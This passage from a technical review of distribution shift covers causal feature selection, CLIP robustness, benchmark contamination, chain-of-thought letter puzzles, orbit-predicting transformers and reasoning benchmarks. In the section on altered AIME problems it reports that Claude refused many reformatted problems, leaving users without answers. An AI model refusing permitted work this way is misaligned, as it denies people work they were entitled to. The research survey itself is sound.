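Nastl and Hardt separated these two problems by choosing the causal features themselves instead of asking an algorithm to find them. They assembled 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each used real records and a real difference between groups. In five of the tasks, the groups and features were:

| Task | Training group | Test group | Features: all / arguably causal / causal | Accuracy lost by a constant answer |
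|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 / 17 / 4 | 4.7 points |
| Death in hospital | Intensive-care patients not on Medicare | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 3.9 points |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Other routes of admission | Emergency room | 46 / 42 / 5 | 7.8 points |
| Students' answers to online exercises | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 / 13 / 9 | 13.2 points |
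| Low college completion rate | Some types of institution | Other types | 118 / 34 / 11 | 18.4 points |

The last column is the shift gap of a model that gives everyone the same answer. Such a model uses no relationships, so its gap comes only from a change in how common the outcome is. A shift gap in these tasks is therefore not by itself evidence that a learned relationship no longer holds.

The researchers sorted the features using published research, government sources and the help of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. For diabetes, these were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider set of arguably causal features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome and those that may both affect it and be affected by it. Obesity raises the risk of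 diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure and heart disease in people with diabetes. Some features, such as the year of the survey, fitted none of these groups.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 or 23 kinds of model, with 50 settings for each. The models included decision trees, neural networks and, where a task had enough training environments, invariant risk minimisation and related causal methods. They chose the settings on held-out data from the training group, so the test group could not influence the choice. In the main experiments, they trained about 42,000 models.

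In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test groups, up to statistical error. Models with arguably causal features came next, and those with only causal features came last. In 7 tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Using all features also gave a significantly smaller shift gap than using causal features in 7 tasks. Causal features gave a smaller gap in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the model predicted the same outcome for every patient.

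Effects of the outcome were also useful, although one would expect them to be the least reliable predictors. Five tasks had features that the researchers considered anti-causal. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training group, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test group. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved test-group accuracy in all five tasks.

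Special causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments to use them. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, and PC, the best-known algorithm of another kind, did so in four of 14. One of the causes PC returned for unemployment was the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

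Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their sorting of features surely contains mistakes, so they repeated the experiments after moving single features in or out of the causal sets. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets beat the full set only in the task about students' answers, and all of those subsets left out the skill that an exercise tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, but the skill is also one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not support the case for causal features.

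Comparing models that use all features with models that use only arguably causal features is less informative in some tasks than in others. In sepsis prediction, 39 of the 40 features were arguably causal, so the two models could hardly differ. Across the study, the two models' shift gaps were indistinguishable in 15 of 16 tasks. The evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes is therefore stronger than the evidence against using every plausible cause.

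### Why the causal theory can still be right

The theorem behind causal predictors concerns the worst case. Suppose the features include every direct cause of the outcome, the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, and the new environment results from an intervention on the features. The predictor based on the true causal relationship then has the lowest possible maximum error over all such interventions, however large:

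θ(causal) = the θ that minimises max_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and Q ranges over the distributions that interventions on the features can produce.

We can calculate how large a shift this requires using an example from Arjovsky and colleagues. A cause X₁ produces the outcome Y = X₁ + noise, and Y produces an effect X₂ = Y + noise. The noise in X₂ has a variance of 1, while the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. If the environments are the same size, ordinary regression learns to predict Y as about 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂, with an average squared error of 0.94. The causal predictor uses X₁ alone and has an error of 15.

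If someone sets X₂ to one million, the ordinary model's predictions are wrong by about 940,000, while the causal predictor's error stays at 15. The causal predictor is therefore much better in the worst case. But if the new environment only makes X₂ a noisier sign of Y, the ordinary model remains more accurate until the variance of that noise exceeds 17, compared with 1 in training. Discarding any shortcut improves accuracy only when the environment changes enough, and in this example the change must be large.

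Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in simulations where they varied the type and strength of the shift. Using all features gave the best accuracy unless the shift was strong and changed only the features caused by the outcome.

Real data can also violate the theorem's assumptions. A survey that records education, smoking, sex and marital status leaves out most causes of diabetes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people of normal weight and 65% of obese people have a disease, whatever their sex. In the training group 20% of people are obese, and in the test group 80%, but the biology of the disease is the same in both. A model that uses only sex predicts that everyone is healthy, and its accuracy falls from 83% to 47%. A model that also uses weight falls from 89% to 71%, so it is more accurate in both groups and has half the shift gap.

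Leaving out a feature can thus turn a covariate shift into a concept shift. The risk for people of the same sex and weight is the same in both groups, but if we match people only by sex, it rises from 17% in one group to 53% in the other. This agrees with an explanation Nastl and Hardt offer for their results. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one group is also the best for the other, so developers should use all the features they have to approximate it as closely as possible.

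The mechanism may also differ between groups. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. They write that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal.

These results count against the claim that learned models lose more performance under a shift than mechanistic ones. In 16 realistic tasks, using causal knowledge to choose features did not reduce the loss. But the models with causal features still learned the relationship between those features and the outcome from data, without equations for how diabetes develops or why people lose their jobs. The study therefore tests a common way of using causal knowledge, but not whether a model with a detailed mechanism would do better. It also covers only tabular data about people, and Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods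 on images of wild animals.

### Data that would favour causal methods

A dataset on which causal features should perform best would need to record the main causes of the outcome, and these would have to predict it well. It would also need a non-causal feature that predicts the outcome even better in training, but whose relationship with the outcome changes greatly or reverses afterwards, while the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same. A method that has to discover the unstable feature for itself would also need several training environments in which that relationship varies. The coloured digits have all these properties because their designers put them there. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should now find real datasets that have them.

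They suggest two candidates from medicine. In the first, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of death, so that doctors could treat them at home. Patients with a history of asthma had lower mortality than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A model that learned this relationship could recommend sending them home, which would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk. This shift is a direct intervention on treatment, and ordinary test data from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger.

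The second involves hospital records. Models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but they remained surprisingly accurate when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt say this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. It also fits a simpler explanation, that experts had mapped the old and new codes to the same concepts.

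Developers may be able to wait until they have data from the new environment before deciding whether to rely only on causes. Kostin and colleagues study the case where there are many records from the old environment and a few labelled cases from the new one. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and two kinds of symptom. One kind looks different in a population with another skin tone, and nobody knows whether the other does too. The developers can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes and the uncertain symptoms, then use the new cases to choose between them.

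For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed to choose between the two models is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new environment. No algorithm can reliably choose with substantially fewer, even with unlimited old records. Their procedure needs about twice as many cases when Δ halves, whereas simple cross-validation may need four times as many. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a few labelled cases are enough to show which model to use. After a mild shift, the developers may be unable to tell which model is better, but they also lose little by picking the wrong one.

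## Image classifiers trained on larger and more varied data

Developers can train a model on data from enough sources to cover most of the inputs it will receive in use, instead of searching a few environments for stable relationships. Image classification is a good test of this approach because researchers have measured how much accuracy drops under distribution shift on the same tasks for years, with thousands of models.

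### How researchers measure the gap

The best-known task is ImageNet, in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" or "rocking chair". Researchers measure a shift gap by building a second test set with some or all of the same classes. For ImageNetV2, they repeated the original collection procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R of art and other renditions, and ObjectNet of objects photographed from varied angles against random backgrounds. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. People, by contrast, do about equally well on both test sets.

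In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy before and after a shift in the data. In most comparisons, the first predicted the second almost perfectly. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years. In experiments on smaller photographs, networks stayed on the same line when their size, training time or number of training images changed.

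The relationship between accuracy on the old and new tests is a straight line only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Suppose a model scores 75% on the old test and 63% on the new one. On the probit scale, its score falls from 0.67 to 0.33, a loss of 0.34. If the line has a slope of 1, every model on it loses 0.34. A model that scores 90% on the old test should then score about 83% on the new one, and one that scores 99% should score about 98%. The gap between the two accuracies shrinks from 12 points to 7 and then to about 1, only because the models are better at the original task.

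To separate this effect from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as its accuracy above what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and β is the line for ordinary models. If a new model scores 90% on the old test and 87% on the new one, and β(90%) is 83%, then its shift gap is 3 points and its effective robustness is 87 − 83 = 4 points.

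A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. On a test that used neighbouring frames of the same video, these models scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But for one common network, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the line because their accuracy on the original frames had fallen even further.

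Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which use new, unaltered images. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and on ImageNetV2 it typically added only 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its original accuracy predicted. In 2020, more data of the same kind made models more accurate after a shift, but hardly anything made them more robust than their original accuracy predicted.

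### Gradual decline

Some engineers call a component "brittle" if it works well within certain limits and breaks when conditions exceed them. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) argues that neural networks fit neither half of this description. Even within their limits, they fail far more often than safety standards allow. The best ImageNet models of the time misclassified more than one image in 100. A system that processes ten images per second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the lowest aviation standard, which is one failure in a thousand hours.

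To test the second half, Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or partly covering them, each at ten strengths. He tested five networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, but it fell more suddenly for some alterations. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering about the same area. Lohn did not test people on these images, but he compared published results for a speech recogniser with those for human listeners. On clear recordings, the recogniser got 5.2% of words wrong and people got 5.8% wrong. With real background noise, the recogniser got 21.6% wrong and people 11.8%.

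These results are evidence against a sudden drop in accuracy at the edge of the training distribution, but not against brittleness in this report's sense, which depends on how much performance is lost. Average accuracy can also decline smoothly even if a network fails abruptly on each photograph, because the level of blur at which it fails can differ between photographs. And Lohn altered images by degrees, whereas many real shifts are abrupt, as when networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays were applied to images from a different hospital.

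### CLIP and the source of its robustness

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It learned to give an image and its own text similar internal representations, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, reports that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy instead of 12.

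Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for this improvement: the number of images, the kind of images, the text used in training, the phrases used in classification, and the training objective of matching images with their text. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP.

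In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million captioned Flickr images, because CLIP training on this collection does produce effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes by searching the captions for class names, which gave labels for 11% of the images. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the full collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The phrases and the training objective also made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the cause. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Text helps indirectly, because it lets developers use varied images without paying people to label them.

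Further training on narrower data can undo part of the gain in robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models became less robust after further training on ImageNet but remained more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. The gain also depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, except under natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

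### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's training data came from the web, which contains sketches, paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. CLIP may do well on sketches because it has learned what objects look like in general, or because it has seen many sketches. One research group ran two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, to find out which.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with about 201 million images from ImageNet and LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million images and left a collection no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.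 CLIP scored 50.2% on the sketches when trained on the full collection and 44.8% when trained on the reduced one.

The second model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At that accuracy, the line for ImageNet models predicts a score of only about 14% on sketches. The model scored about 31 points above that prediction, which is its effective robustness. Its accuracy fell by 24 points from photographs to sketches, rather than the predicted 54. The researchers concluded that close resemblance between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

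But if a sketch of a dog is removed, a model can still learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats. In the second experiment, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They trained a classifier on 13,000 hand-labelled images to tell photographs from renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the reduced collections from 2023 were renditions. They then selected 57 million web images that were almost certainly photographs and trained CLIP models on these and on three other collections of the same size. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests.

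| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The number of images stayed the same, so the difference must come from their content. The researchers repeated the comparison between photographs and random web images with smaller collections. At every size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs was only about 40% as accurate as the model trained on random web images on most rendition tests. They conclude that training on web-scale data "merely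 creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of data, and they expect the same result for larger collections. This is an extrapolation, because the largest collections now in use have far more than 57 million images.

The two experiments are compatible if a model can recognize a sketch of a dog after learning about dogs from photographs and about sketches from sketches of other things. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this directly and found that CLIP can do it, but only weakly, and that its success depends on what else the training data contain. The training data therefore need to include some sketches, though not of every object.

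### When the line bends or reverses

Fang and colleagues' experiments, and much of the optimism about scale, rely on a linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift. Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. In one, models looked for tumours in tissue images, and the test images came from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were right about 95% of the time at the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so a developer could not have predicted which models would fail from their accuracy at the original hospitals alone.

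The relationship can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported such cases in several real datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the correct answer, and these details may change after the shift.

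Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a rising line because they do not include the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. In the earlier example with a stable and an unstable feature, the model that uses the shortcut is more accurate in training and after a mild shift, but less accurate after a full reversal. The line therefore depends on which shifts the benchmark's designers chose, as well as on how the models learn.

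The rising lines on benchmarks built from new hospitals or later satellite images could be read as evidence that harmful reversals are rare, since these benchmarks represent real shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), looks for reversals within the same benchmarks. According to MIT IMES in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another. They then searched the second setting for examples that the models most accurate in the first setting tended to get wrong.

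An average can hide such examples. Suppose 80% of the images after a shift belong to group A and 20% to group B. An older model scores 60% on both. A newer model, more accurate before the shift, scores 75% on A and 40% on B, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68%. This is 8 points higher than the older model's, even though the newer model is 20 points less accurate on group B.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found groups of images in widely used benchmarks on which models with higher average accuracy did worse. A search for images that better models get wrong will always find some. Some of these are likely to be mislabelled, since a better model is more likely to reject a wrong label. But the images in these groups shared recognisable features, which random labelling errors would not explain. The researchers also separated out images that were simply hard to classify. Their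 result does not show how often users will meet such groups, but it gives reason to doubt that a rising average means models are free of harmful shortcuts.

### Fixed or moved?

Robustness tests that used to fall outside the training distribution often no longer do. For years, researchers measured robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs altered with noise, blur and simulated weather. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that training sets collected from the web already contain such images, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Across 58 models, average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and the models differed much more from one another.

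The average is low partly because Li and colleagues chose distortions that models found difficult and set the maximum strength at a level where either people or a standard network could only guess. Their comparison with people is more informative. Nineteen students sorted distorted images into 16 categories after seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or outperformed the best students, whereas people had outperformed models in earlier studies of this kind. Li and colleagues therefore found that new distortions still cause large losses in accuracy, but that the best models' losses are no worse than a person's under the same conditions.

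Models that combine images with language also still lose accuracy when the data distribution changes. *OODBench* (2026) tested several on yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50%. One model scored 89% on familiar kinds of image and 64% on one of the benchmark's two unfamiliar sets. Prompting models to reason step by step helped little on the harder images and made several models worse. The models tested include GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are well behind today's best, so the size of these losses may be out of date.

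Those who say that more varied data has only changed which images models fail on can cite the removal experiments. Removing drawings from the training data eliminates most of the accuracy on drawings, and adding more photographs does not restore it. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen makes a related criticism of a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Mayilvahanan and colleagues add that models should be able to interpret abstract drawings without seeing any in training, because people interpret them easily. But that comparison is unfair, because almost every adult has seen thousands of drawings.

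For someone who needs to classify drawings, though, the improvement is real. A model trained on both drawings and photographs recognises more than twice as many drawings as one trained only on photographs. The only "illusion" is the belief that the same model would do equally well on a style missing from its training data. Training on one style can also reduce the data needed to learn another. In the 2024 experiment, models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

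The two-worlds proof predicts this result. Adding drawings to the training data removes them from the unfamiliar region, which reduces the minimum error for anyone who uses drawings but does not help with inputs still missing from the data. The persistence claim is therefore wrong about more varied data when that data covers the shift, though in these experiments it holds for more data of the old kind. A similar argument about coverage arises over language models and reasoning tasks.

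Whether the remaining brittleness matters depends on which images it affects. For photographs and drawings of everyday objects, the web supplies examples of most styles that users will ask about, and the images that models still get wrong include distorted ones that people also find hard. Tissue slides, however, look different from one hospital to the next because each hospital stains and scans them in its own way. In Miller and colleagues' tests, pretraining on ImageNet did not make performance at a new hospital any more predictable. Stronger artificial variation of the training images reduced the spread in performance between models but did not eliminate it.

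## Language models on tasks unlike their training data

The experiments that removed drawings from an image model's training data worked because the researchers had every image and could sort them by style. Few people can do this for a leading language model, because its developer trains it on much of the public web and rarely publishes the data. A test question may also appear in the training data in different words. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they fully control, and others write new tests after the developer has collected the training data.

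### How much of a test a model has already seen

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the overlap between training data and test items for Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ from a test item in wording but give a model all it needs to solve that test item. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, and used another language model to judge the closest matches.

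The training data of the language model Olmo contained at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers usually filter out test questions by searching for matching strings of text, which misses duplicates that are worded differently. Combined, all the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed about 11% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. One of the training sets also contained about half of a logic benchmark word for word, but Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

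The researchers then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems hardly changed accuracy. Nor did accuracy improve on a related test of detective stories, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo scored close to chance throughout.

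Scores on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data. They had found no duplicates of MuSR itself in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows that contamination can inflate scores, not that it had inflated Olmo's. It also means that keeping test questions secret does not ensure they are far from a model's training distribution, because the model may have trained on questions of the same type.

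### Step-by-step reasoning on letter puzzles

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning carries over to new tasks, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an artificial set of problems in which they knew every training example. Each problem gives a string of letters and two operations to carry out in order. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model must write the string after the first operation and then the final string.

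| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Both strings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% |
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 0.01% |
| Replace–replace | Replace–move | 0% |
| Replace–replace | Move–move | 0% |

In the second row, the network had practised both operations and only had to combine them in a new way. It always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the final one wrong. When the researchers trained a network on replace–move and tested it on move–replace, it got every final string right and every intermediate string wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the network could reach the right answer by applying the operations in the order it had learned. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written steps imitate patterns in the training data and are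 not logical inference.

The second row also has a simpler explanation. In those three training combinations, "replace" always follows "move". A network that ignores the second instruction whenever the first is "move" therefore makes no training errors, and on move–move it produces the observed pattern of a correct first string and a wrong second one. The training data underspecify the task, as they do when two features always agree. A person told to move a letter twice would do so, and users would expect the same of a model, so this is brittleness. But the person has followed thousands of other instructions, while the network was trained on only three combinations.

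Networks trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters until the string had four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into a problem hurt performance more than deleting or changing an existing one.

The failures were easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues continued training the network on data that included about 0.015% from the new combination, it learned the combination quickly. This is strong evidence against the persistence claim for this kind of shift.

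The paper also includes a theorem. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

where B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the worst loss a model can have. The theorem therefore allows any result on new combinations, including a perfect score. The evidence for failure comes entirely from the experiments.

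It is unclear how far these experiments apply to large models. Networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters behaved alike, and so did two existing language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after further training on the puzzles. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatch between training and test data matters more than scale. But leading models also train on more varied tasks, and making a network larger doesn't test the effect of that variety. The two existing models had varied pretraining, but they learned the puzzles from the same narrow examples, which may have taught them the same shortcut. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a small network trained on many different causal graphs learned a method that worked on new ones. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure Δ for commercial models, because their training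 data are secret.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also answers other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

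Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network on which most language models are based, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r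 is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible for a learner with the right description of the planets.

The planets in this test resembled those in training, and only the question was new. The network is therefore brittle only if its users expected it to have learned gravity along with orbits. Vafa and colleagues argue that people expect this of foundation models, which developers train once on a broad task and then adapt to many others.

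Something similar happened with networks trained on the board game Othello. Their top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time. But when researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. This partial knowledge still helped with new questions. A transformer first trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy at predicting which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

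Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet relative to its sun, with the strength of the force given at 10 of them and labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Anyone who guesses that the outcome follows an inverse-square law can do this from a single value. In the published example, the squared distance falls from about 728 to 657 over the sequence, so the force should rise by about 11%. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, so they failed to recognise or apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, and the three models are well behind today's best, so it only partly answers the objection that small networks do not represent large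 ones.

A direct reply came from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) in *From Kepler to Newton*, who changed the design of the network until it did represent forces. Newton's law implies that a planet's next position depends only on its last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (GM/r³) × current position × (time step)²

Here M is the mass of the sun and G is the gravitational constant. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

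- They gave the network positions as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so their network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly.
- They added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors before they accumulated.
- They varied the number of past positions that the network could use.

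With 100 past positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activations almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions less well.

A transformer trained on observed data could therefore learn a representation of force. But the researchers had to know that two positions are enough, which is part of Newton's mechanism, so the improved network is no longer purely empirical in the strict sense. The network that had learned Kepler's ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that had learned Newton's force. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would therefore pick the ellipses, just as choosing a model by its error on held-out data favours a shortcut over a stable feature.

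Liu and colleagues also made the task easier. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas the sun's mass varied tenfold in the earlier study, and two positions are not enough to determine an unknown mass. Finding forces in a network's activations also does not prove that the network uses them. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would perform better on motion unlike any in its training data.

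### Familiar problems in altered form

Researchers cannot control the training data of large commercial models, so they test these models with new questions. One inexpensive method is to alter problems that the models already solve. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed changes of text and formatting to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It tested eight models that were among the best in early 2026.

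The leading commercial models mostly withstood the changes, except for Anthropic's Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered problems. A refusal is not an error in reasoning, but it still leaves the user without an answer. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse. Their accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the changes, and by up to 100% on some of them. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters also became less accurate on later problems when they had to solve several unrelated problems in a row. The results depend strongly on the model tested, so a large loss on reformatted problems is not a general property of language models.

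A model that recognises a reformatted problem could still answer from memory, because the mathematics is unchanged. *ReverseMath* (2026) tests for this by inverting problems. Suppose the original problem asks for the length of a rectangle that is 6 cm wide and has an area of 42 cm². The inverted problem gives the width and the length, 7 cm, and asks for the area. A model that still answers 7 has probably recalled the original. Research by Du and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper, suggests that a single model can both memorise and reason, which would make the two hard to separate by accuracy alone. If models do answer from memory, they should repeat original answers less often on newer benchmarks, because newer problems have had less time to spread across the web.

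### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Altered problems still belong to a familiar type. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI competitions, tries to write tests of an unfamiliar type that require learning something new during the test. In the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, how objects behave and how to win.

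| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Below 20% until 2024 | Effectively saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (best model at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

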